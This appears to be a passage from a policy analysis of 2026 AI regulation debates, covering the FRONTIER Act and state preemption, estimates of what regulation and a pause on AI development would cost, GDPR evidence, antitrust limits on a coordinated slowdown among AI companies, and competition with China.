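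The bill's safety standard is debatable too. Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring enormous medical advances could pass despite a risk many people would find intolerable, and the bill doesn't specify how to weigh new medicines against possible deaths. Federal regulators could clarify this by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but if they didn't, a state could not set a stricter standard.

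Consumer advocates worried instead that a law on catastrophes would remove protections against everyday harm. The July changes persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group, to support the bill, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Pueblo nurse whom a lender refused would keep her rights under Colorado's law on the use of decision software but would gain no new rights from the FRONTIER Act.

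Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions also opposed the June draft. The draft did require employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. The FRONTIER Act omits this requirement, so unions have less to fear from its preemption but would also gain less if it passed. Its sponsors can answer that states remain free to act, as Connecticut did when it required employers to disclose whether mass layoffs are related to AI.

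The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups also opposed the June draft. One practical difficulty for companies is that there is no settled way to audit a frontier model's safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem with a similar plan from OpenAI, which it said relied on evaluation and audit methods that "do not yet exist". Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors must submit their methods before they are licensed, and the largest developers have at least a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable licence is issued.

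That schedule is fair to companies but could leave the public without an independent judgment of their precautions. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an assessor would never begin, yet the limit on state law would still prevent states from requiring such assessments themselves. Large developers would still undergo yearly audits, but these would mainly check whether a company followed its own framework.

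Licensed assessors would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Without this immunity, few organisations might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity removes a strong incentive to be thorough, and the threat of losing a licence may not fully replace that incentive.

### Why the bills have stalled

Each change to the limits on state law can win some votes and lose others. Broad limits attract members who dislike the patchwork of state laws but alienate those whose states have passed strong ones. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours. If Congress removes the limits, members who accepted federal duties mainly to get uniform rules may withdraw their support.

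The FRONTIER Act was introduced with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no action after the bill's referral to committees in July. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had pushed that month for a committee vote and for new rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach. In a letter on 16 September, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), Obernolte, Trahan and eight other members urged House leaders to act and noted that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Those leaders had not prioritized even bipartisan bills, so disagreement over state law isn't the only obstacle.

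Senate negotiators also disagreed over who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, and in October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also proposed a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cruz, who chairs that committee, had cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety.

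None of these proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, so members who prefer a floor have little reason to accept a ceiling now. To enact a floor, they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The SAFE AI Act suggests that some Republicans may support a floor, since Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants her state to be able to "set safeguards of their own".

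## Innovation: what pauses and safeguards cost

Opponents of pauses and opponents of safeguards both warn that regulation will keep useful technology from the public. They often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence. First, rules may raise companies' compliance costs, which researchers can measure using accounts and surveys. Second, rules may reduce the number of new products. Researchers test this by comparing launches, patents or investment in places with and without a rule, before and after it begins. Third, a pause may delay or prevent better AI and so deprive people of its benefits. An estimate of that loss depends on how much better the next models would have been.

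Compliance spending and lost or delayed products don't always occur together. A company can pay a large compliance bill and launch its product anyway, or drop a product for fear of a fine without spending anything on lawyers. A pause on training involves little paperwork but might delay a valuable drug.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for large technology companies, published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, which estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. S&P Global reported the figure as the saving from a ten-year suspension.

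CCIA expects $39 billion of this to come from cheaper government contracts. At its 2024 rate, the government would spend about $1.3 trillion over ten years on consultants, accountants and other professional services. CCIA assumes that uniform rules would raise these firms' use of AI by 20 percent and that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 3 percent, which is correct only if 20 more workers in every hundred start using AI. If half of them already used it, a 20 percent increase would add only 10 in every hundred, and the saving would be $19.5 billion. For the government to save either amount, contractors would also have to pass the whole saving on in lower prices.

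The remaining $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA bases this figure on *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon expects AI to make the US economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035 than it would be without AI. CCIA converts this into about $660 billion of extra output in 2035 and, because the gain builds up gradually, roughly $3.2 trillion over the ten years. It then assumes that the government collects 17.3 percent of this, which is tax revenue's historical share of the economy.

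CCIA's calculation depends most on the assumption that preemption accounts for all of AI's gain. Arnon compares an economy with AI to one without it, so the calculation implies that state laws would otherwise wipe out AI's entire contribution to growth. CCIA itself predicts only that adoption would slow. If preemption accounts for half of the gain, the total falls to about $320 billion. CCIA's assumption about contractors implies a much smaller share. If uniform rules raised adoption by 20 percent across the whole economy, and the gain were proportional to adoption, preemption would account for a sixth of it.

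| Share of AI's gain credited to preemption | Extra tax revenue | Total with cheaper contracts |
|---|---|---|
| All (CCIA's assumption) | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| Half | $281 billion | $320 billion |
| A sixth (20 percent more adoption) | $94 billion | $133 billion |
| None | $0 | $39 billion |

The real share could be smaller still, because nothing in the calculation measures how much any state law has slowed the use of AI.

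Other estimates suggest that CCIA's revenue figure is too high even for AI as a whole. In what Arnon calls a very preliminary analysis, AI would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* puts the reduction in federal debt at roughly $435 billion by 2035. These totals are lower partly because they cover the whole budget, including spending, which AI can also affect. Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* lists higher interest rates and more defence spending as possible effects. Tax revenue may also grow more slowly than the economy, especially if AI shifts income from wages to profits, which the government taxes differently. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that a Yale team found little change in federal revenue in 2030 if AI boosts growth only slowly, whereas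 CCIA counts on $47 billion that year.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, Trevor Wagener, had estimated a saving of up to $269 billion. That version assumed a larger saving on contracts but a flat gain of $120 billion a year in output, whereas the later version assumes the gain grows. Both attribute the entire output gain to preemption. The estimate therefore more than doubled without any new evidence about the effects of state laws.

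Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, relies on a projection for a single state. The Common Sense Institute projected that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Colorado replaced the law before it applied to anyone, so nobody can check the projection against events. We can also infer little from it about the much narrower law that takes effect in January 2027.

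### Europe's data protection law

Researchers have much more experience with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under it, companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and may use the data only for stated purposes. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the losses included apps that people wanted. The researchers used a model of the app market to estimate that users would eventually lose 32 percent of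 the value they got from apps, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that GDPR caused most of this. Their review, *Innovation and the GDPR* (February 2026), points out that Google changed its review process and purged low-quality apps around the same time. Apple's store showed no comparable loss of apps, and Europe accounted for less than 18 percent of the Play Store's app revenue. The law applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was, so Janßen and colleagues also had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. Their survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that GDPR had some effect, though it doesn't show that the law removed a third of all apps. One in seven developers said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already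 developed.

The evidence on investment is stronger and has become more precise. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that European technology ventures struck fewer deals and raised less money after the 2018 rollout than ventures in the US and elsewhere. The effects were largest for newer, data-related and consumer businesses. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) then examined which investors had withdrawn. It compared deals in 24 EU countries with deals in the US from 2014 to 2019, assuming that the two would have followed similar trends without the regulation.

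*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), an NBER summary of a study of 97,717 deals, reports that US investors led 21 percent fewer EU deals, relative to US deals, after the rollout of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The amount invested fell by 13 percent, or about $1.6 billion a year. The study found no statistically significant decline among EU investors. The US decline also eased over time, and more US investors joined deals led by Europeans who knew the local rules. GDPR seems to have reduced foreign investment at first, but the study doesn't show a permanent collapse in European investment.

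German companies also report mostly negative effects. In a 2019 survey by the research institute ZEW, 35 percent of firms said GDPR had complicated innovation, and fewer than 5 percent said it had helped. Yet the law did not reduce their total innovation, at least up to 2020. ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms* reports a shift from products new to the market towards improvements of existing ones. Martin and von Grafenstein estimate that sales from wholly new products fell by 0.9 percent, a small drop that could do lasting damage if it continued year after year. They had expected modest effects overall but concluded that GDPR has had a significant negative effect on innovation.

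The evidence from patents is more mixed. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) examines AI innovation after GDPR was announced. Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation* reports that the study found 10.8 percent fewer AI patents in GDPR countries than in unaffected ones, after accounting for earlier differences.

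Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation*, using data on 4.7 million European patent applications. They found no absolute fall in EU patenting after GDPR, the European Green Deal or the AI Act. EU patents in privacy technology grew by 23 percent after GDPR, compared with 47 percent for US patents, but the EU led among high-quality patents. They attributed only about 2 percent of the gap between EU and US research spending, as a share of the economy, to strict regulation, and far more to industry structure, public research funding and fragmented capital markets.

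This study is weak evidence about AI rules. A privacy law creates demand for privacy technology, so a rise in patents for that technology doesn't show what happened to products that depend on personal data. The researchers measured the AI Act's effect from the Commission's 2021 proposal, with only one later year of data, long before any of the Act's duties applied. Their estimate for research spending uses a general index of product market regulation that doesn't isolate data or AI rules. But they give good reason not to blame regulation for all of Europe's technology gap.

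Evidence from GDPR applies best to rules that cover many small firms or restrict the data they can use. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are a fairly close match, because they apply to small suppliers of hiring and credit software. California's SB 53 is a poor match, because a developer is unlikely to abandon a frontier model to avoid publishing a safety framework, whereas a hobbyist may withdraw a free app to avoid a few days of paperwork.

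The investment findings also may not fully apply to US states, because American investors withdrew from a foreign market with unfamiliar rules, whereas state AI laws affect companies in their home market. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research on a closer parallel, US state privacy laws, which slowed hospitals' and doctors' adoption of data-based medical technology and harmed patients' health. A safeguard can therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect if it keeps a useful product from them.

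### What the AI Act may cost

Nobody has yet observed the full cost of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because they don't apply until December 2027. The best-known estimates come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) carried out for the European Commission when the Act was only a proposal. Their headline figure for compliance costs was 17 percent of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

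Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, uses the Commission's assessment to make a much broader claim. It predicts that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent and that a small firm using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's study, objected to the €400,000 figure. CEPS (2021) had estimated that a quality management system (the procedures a company uses to check and document its work) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest setup cost plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, so Mueller's figure is close to the worst case, in which a firm starts with no such system. A medical device maker that already has one would pay much less.

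The two sides disagreed about how common the worst case is. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the cost of quality systems out of their assessment because most companies making AI already had them. Mueller included it and stressed that the total depends on how many AI systems count as high-risk. If compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of high-risk systems, it adds 1.7 percent to total AI spending when those systems make up a tenth of that spending, and 8.5 percent when they make up half.

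Industry has since produced higher estimates. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put annual operating costs at €300,000, certification at more than €200,000 and personnel at €100,000. Such sums could be decisive for a start-up, but they don't show how many products companies would abandon. Some firms would raise prices, and others would spread the cost over several products or find that customers already demanded much of the work.

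### Trust, adoption and the cost of delay

Supporters of safeguards reply that good rules can increase innovation. Nat Purser, then at Public Knowledge, told S&P Global that a framework for AI was "critical to ensuring consumer trust and driving innovation". A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool sooner if an independent expert had tested it, and a job applicant might accept hiring software if a person can overrule its decisions.

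Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He compares AI to the car industry, where he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. The comparison is limited because governments also subsidised electric cars. The venture capital studies contradict his claim about investment, at least for GDPR's first years.

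Some direct evidence supports the trust argument. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of one well-known company that had to ask its customers again for permission to use their data. The share who agreed to at least some data collection rose from 57 to 72 percent, and sales also rose. But only 4.7 percent agreed to share their location and 3.5 percent to let third parties have their data, so an unknown start-up that depends on such data might see no benefit. Several other studies found that website visits or online revenue fell by roughly 5 to 15 percent after GDPR, although part of the fall in visits may reflect people who refused tracking and so were no longer counted.

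Rules can also push companies into useful changes they had put off. Among 11 large US financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in AI and had more AI innovations that raised revenue. The researchers attribute this to GDPR forcing the companies to organise their data, which made AI easier to use. However, the sample is very small, and these rich American companies may have little in common with a 20-person supplier in Europe.

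Antitrust enforcement can encourage investment by protecting new companies from established ones. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) studied the closure of field offices of the US antitrust division. After the closures, start-ups in the affected areas raised less venture capital and produced less innovation, especially in industries dominated by a few firms. This finding supports rules that restrain powerful companies, but gives much weaker support to duties that start-ups themselves must meet.

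A rule can build trust only if people expect someone to enforce it. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (2025) cites an April 2025 survey in which 62 percent of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Another law might not reassure them until they saw it work.

Repeated delays can also be expensive. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that reopening the AI Act would create legal uncertainty, erode trust and undermine the work of responsible companies that had prepared. BEUC gave no figure, but the CEPS estimates suggest that a firm that had built a new quality system for the original date of August 2026 would spend roughly €95,000 maintaining it over the 16-month delay, on top of the cost of setting it up. A competitor that had counted on a delay and not prepared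 would have spent nothing. The firm that prepared may recover some of this money if its customers value the checks, but otherwise both firms will have learned that waiting saves money.

Delay can still be worthwhile if it spares many firms from preparing for badly designed rules. Colorado's companies no longer need the risk management programmes that the state's first AI law would have required, so those that waited avoided some wasted work. But uncertainty can also persist for years after a rule takes effect. In surveys by the German digital industry association Bitkom, about 80 percent of companies still called legal uncertainty a key challenge six years after GDPR took effect.

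### Halting training and halting use

During a pause on frontier training, people could still use existing models to write software, answer customers or search for drugs, and businesses could find new uses for them. A halt to the use of existing models would end those benefits at once.

Arnon's projection multiplies the share of the economy's work where AI is worth using by the cost saved on that work, then adjusts for how many businesses have adopted AI. Arnon estimates that current tools save an average of 25 percent of labour costs on a task and expects the saving to reach 40 percent over the coming decades. On these estimates, ending the use of AI would give up the whole saving, while ending only the development of better models would give up the improvement from 25 to 40 percent.

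A temporary pause would cost less than a permanent one. Suppose the saving from AI would otherwise rise steadily from 25 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2045, and a two-year pause delays the whole path by two years. In 2035 AI would save 31 percent instead of 32.5 percent, so its benefit would be about 5 percent smaller. The loss that year would be roughly $30 billion of the $660 billion benefit that CCIA derived from Arnon's projection. A ban on using AI still in force in 2035 would cost the full $660 billion.

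The $30 billion estimate may well be far too low. Arnon based the 25 percent on studies of tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. The projection also leaves out new products and AI's effect on innovation, which could be the greatest benefits of more advanced models. The highest forecast CCIA lists for AI's effect on the US economy in 2035 is $5.3 trillion, a figure derived from work by the investment company Vanguard. With that forecast, the same 5 percent loss would be about $245 billion. If AI were improving faster than in this example, two years of progress would also be worth a larger share.

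The cost would also grow with the length of the pause. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) explains that some inventions raise productivity growth only until nearly everyone who can benefit has adopted them, while others have longer-lasting effects because they keep improving and lead to further inventions. During a short pause, businesses could still gain a lot from existing models, since only about a quarter of US workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. After a decade, many of those gains would be exhausted, and the lack of improvements to the models would matter much more.

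Economic output doesn't capture every loss. If a pause on new models delayed a cure by two years, some patients would die as a result. The delay could be shorter if researchers could make the same discovery with existing models, or if clinical trials were the main obstacle. These estimates of loss also leave out the harm from any disaster that a pause might prevent, so they don't show whether a pause is worthwhile.

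The proposed pauses differ widely in how much benefit they would delay or remove. Going by the forecasts for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's six-week delay probably postpones benefits by only a few days. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would halt work on new advanced systems for much longer. If courts read the bill's permanent ban broadly enough to cover existing models, people would lose benefits they already have. Halting data centre construction would leave current models running but could slow their spread, because serving more users takes more computing power.

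### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Compliance costs will be the easiest to measure. Once Colorado's law applies in January 2027 and the EU's high-risk duties apply that December, regulators could ask a sample of companies what they spent. The figures should separate setup costs from yearly ones and leave out work the companies would have done anyway. Whether to count that work was the main source of the disagreement in 2021.

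Researchers could test whether rules reduce the number of products by counting the hiring and credit tools on sale in Colorado and in similar states without such a law, starting before January 2027. In Europe, they will have to allow for the exemption for systems already on the market, which gives suppliers a reason to launch before December 2027. A fall in launches in 2028 could simply mean that suppliers released products early.

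A similar comparison would test CCIA's claim. If businesses in states with strict AI laws used AI 2 percent less than similar businesses elsewhere, and every state would pass such laws without preemption, then preemption would account for about 2 percent of AI's gain, reducing CCIA's $561 billion to about $11 billion.

A lender could test the effect on trust by offering a randomly chosen half of its applicants a guaranteed human review and seeing whether they completed their applications more often than the other half. If they did, the lender could weigh the extra business against the cost of the reviews.

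Researchers could estimate part of the benefit a pause would delay by giving similar groups of workers successive generations of models and comparing the quality and speed of their work. This would show how much one more generation helps in ordinary jobs. It would not measure the value of scientific discoveries that only a later model could make, and much of the case against a long pause depends on those discoveries.

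## Competition between companies and between countries

A rule that costs the AI industry little overall can still ruin some companies, and a pause that only one country observes can help that country's rivals. A proposal may therefore change who controls useful AI even if it delays very little of it.

### Compliance costs and company size

Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most. Suppose a safety law's tests, audit and legal work cost every developer $2 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.01 percent. Chen (2026) similarly argues in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that a company with thousands of engineers can build a testing and auditing department, but a laboratory of 40 people can't.

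Lawmakers can respond by exempting small companies. Chen writes that neither the White House Accord nor the bills in Congress appear to scale duties to company size, but the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both do. The $20 million start-up would owe only basic disclosures and reports under either one, even if it had managed to train a frontier model.

Thresholds also create problems. A company with $490 million in revenue might hold back a product that would take it over SB 53's $500 million threshold, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. Exempt suppliers' biggest customers may demand the audits anyway. But a start-up can usually survive these pressures more easily than a bill for 10 percent of its revenue.

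### How a pause could protect the leaders

A pause might preserve the existing ranking of companies. If lawmakers stopped all training runs above 10²⁵ operations but let companies keep selling existing models, the leaders would keep earning income from their best products. A challenger that planned to overtake them with a larger model couldn't train it. The leaders could also use the money they saved on training to buy more chips for when the pause ended.

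A halt on building data centres would help established companies more directly. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, finished sites could keep running. A newcomer without a data centre would have to rent computing power, possibly from its competitors, at a price that scarcity had pushed up.

Some effects would work against the leaders. Their rivals could catch up by improving their methods on models below the threshold, while the leaders had nothing better to release. The waiting period that Amodei proposes could also narrow the gap if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because it would delay the leading company but not its rivals.

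### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, compares it to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could bring a cheaper generic to market. The piece accuses Amodei of something similar because he wants the government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It describes this as a restriction on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that gives its model away has less income to pay for tests.

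David Sacks has made the charge since well before the slowdown debate. In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI czar, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for most of a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

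Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on a podcast he co-hosts. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker had said on the show that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". This is second-hand evidence of Amodei's views. In a reply on X, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely without regulation. He said that equating regulation with capture is a Silicon Valley shorthand that oversimplifies the world, and that many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

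When Amodei and the heads of rival laboratories called for a slowdown in September, Sacks again spoke of regulatory capture. He said they also had another motive, because their companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). A slowdown that bound every company would reduce that exposure without letting any rival pull ahead.

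President Trump also attacked the same request, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His argument contradicts Sacks's, because rules that would bankrupt the leading companies would not protect them from competition.

Anthropic has a lot to gain from a slowdown that preserves its position. Karpf notes that the company has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can quote that line as an admission of commercial motive, but a company that sincerely feared its own technology would want the same condition, since it could not slow down for long if its rivals took its customers.

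It is therefore more useful to examine whom a particular rule would burden than the motives behind it. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not developing frontier models. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act fit that request. The charge of regulatory capture would be much stronger against a licence that every developer needed and that the leading companies had helped to design. It is strongest against the antitrust exemption that Amodei requested, because the exemption would directly benefit the companies that coordinate.

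### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competitors can raise prices by agreeing to produce less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, without considering the justification. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks like a limit on output.

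A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company that lost could owe treble damages, three times the customers' losses, so its lawyers may not want to risk a lawsuit.

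The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers several versions of the scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers pause when a model fails a safety test:

- **Separate decisions.** Each company decides for itself whether to pause. Without an agreement, the risk is low, but nobody can count on the others to stop.
- **A shared auditor.** Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still halts another's work.
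- **A formal agreement.** The companies promise one another to stop. This carries the greatest risk, because a court might treat it as illegal per se.

Promises, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause credible and more likely to work. But they are also good evidence that the companies have an agreement, which makes the pause more likely to be illegal.

Within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, which they call SpaceXAI, of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California on 18 September. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible victims as paying subscribers.

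The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's favourable response as an acceptance. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one as evidence of intent.

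The consumers don't claim that the safety fears are fake. If the court treats the alleged agreement as illegal per se, the companies' reasons won't matter. But the consumers must still prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Companies can reach the same conclusion separately, and they can work together on safety for several weeks without promising anything about speed. Whatever the outcome, a company's lawyers can now point out that its rivals' customers sued after a public conversation.

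### The refused waiver

A waiver would let the companies make certain agreements without antitrust liability. Stan reports that Amodei wanted a narrow one for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for something much larger, a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A narrow waiver might cover the exchange of test results, while a broad one could let competitors agree when to release their products.

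Regulators alone couldn't fully protect the companies. Felstead notes that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to, and *Buist* shows that private customers can too. Congress could protect the companies from all such suits. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to do so through the annual defence bill.

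Sacks opposed a waiver, which he thought would let the companies form a cartel, but this was not an official decision. Constantin notes that Sacks had left his job as AI czar in March and was chairing the president's council of science advisers. Serving officials were no more supportive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

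Ferguson's concern about combining regulation with the exemption is reasonable. Regulation might keep new companies out of the market while the exemption lets existing ones coordinate. Together they could create a legally protected cartel, even if each had a good safety purpose. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks.

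However, if the companies simply agreed not to build superintelligence, as Sacks himself advises, their agreement might be illegal without a waiver. A company can lawfully slow down by itself, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a consensus among AI developers that no laboratory can risk doing so alone.

The companies may not need a waiver for everything they want to do. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than participants in the debate suggest. Felstead suggests that federal agencies publish guidance on when a court should judge a safety pause by the rule of reason.

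His cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring with one another. The same would be true of companies that obeyed the limits on the pace of development that Amodei proposed in November, if Congress enacted them. A law would also bind companies that had refused to join a private deal, and elected officials would choose its terms.

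This approach seems compatible with a request from 26 state attorneys general. Chen reports that the bipartisan group urged Congress to legislate on AI safety and transparency without protecting the leading companies from competitive pressure. Chen neither names the states nor quotes the request, so it is unclear whether the group would oppose even a narrow waiver. But Congress can regulate safety without reducing competition, because none of the duties in the FRONTIER Act depends on an agreement between competitors.

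### The race with China

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that it would help China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, adding that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accepted that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen.

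His argument is compatible with accepting that AI is dangerous. If advanced AI brings military and economic dominance, a country that stops while its rival continues may lose both, and its own rules won't protect it from AI built abroad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite an example that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used against the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Shortly after the call was published, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

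Amodei shares some of this fear, writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but he claims that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead. Trump's argument is strongest against a long pause that only the United States observes. It is weak against most consumer safeguards, since a Colorado lender can explain why it refused a loan without slowing frontier training. Trump's administration has also accepted some delay for security. Garekar reports that its June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 arose from a fear that people could get around the model's cybersecurity protections.

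TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its title with the AI employees' statement, reports that China's government called the proposed slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and "serve no one's interests".

These remarks condemn how Americans talk about China but neither accept nor rule out limits on AI. China has reason to be wary of Amodei's version, because a slowdown that preserved the American lead would keep China behind. An American negotiator would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits. John Strand, the owner of a security company, told TechRadar that neither power is likely to slow down unless it believes the other will too. He compared the situation to the nuclear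 arms race, in which the danger eventually led rivals to negotiate.

### Whether dropping rules makes a country safer

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". The companies that now want a slowdown once encouraged similar thinking. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

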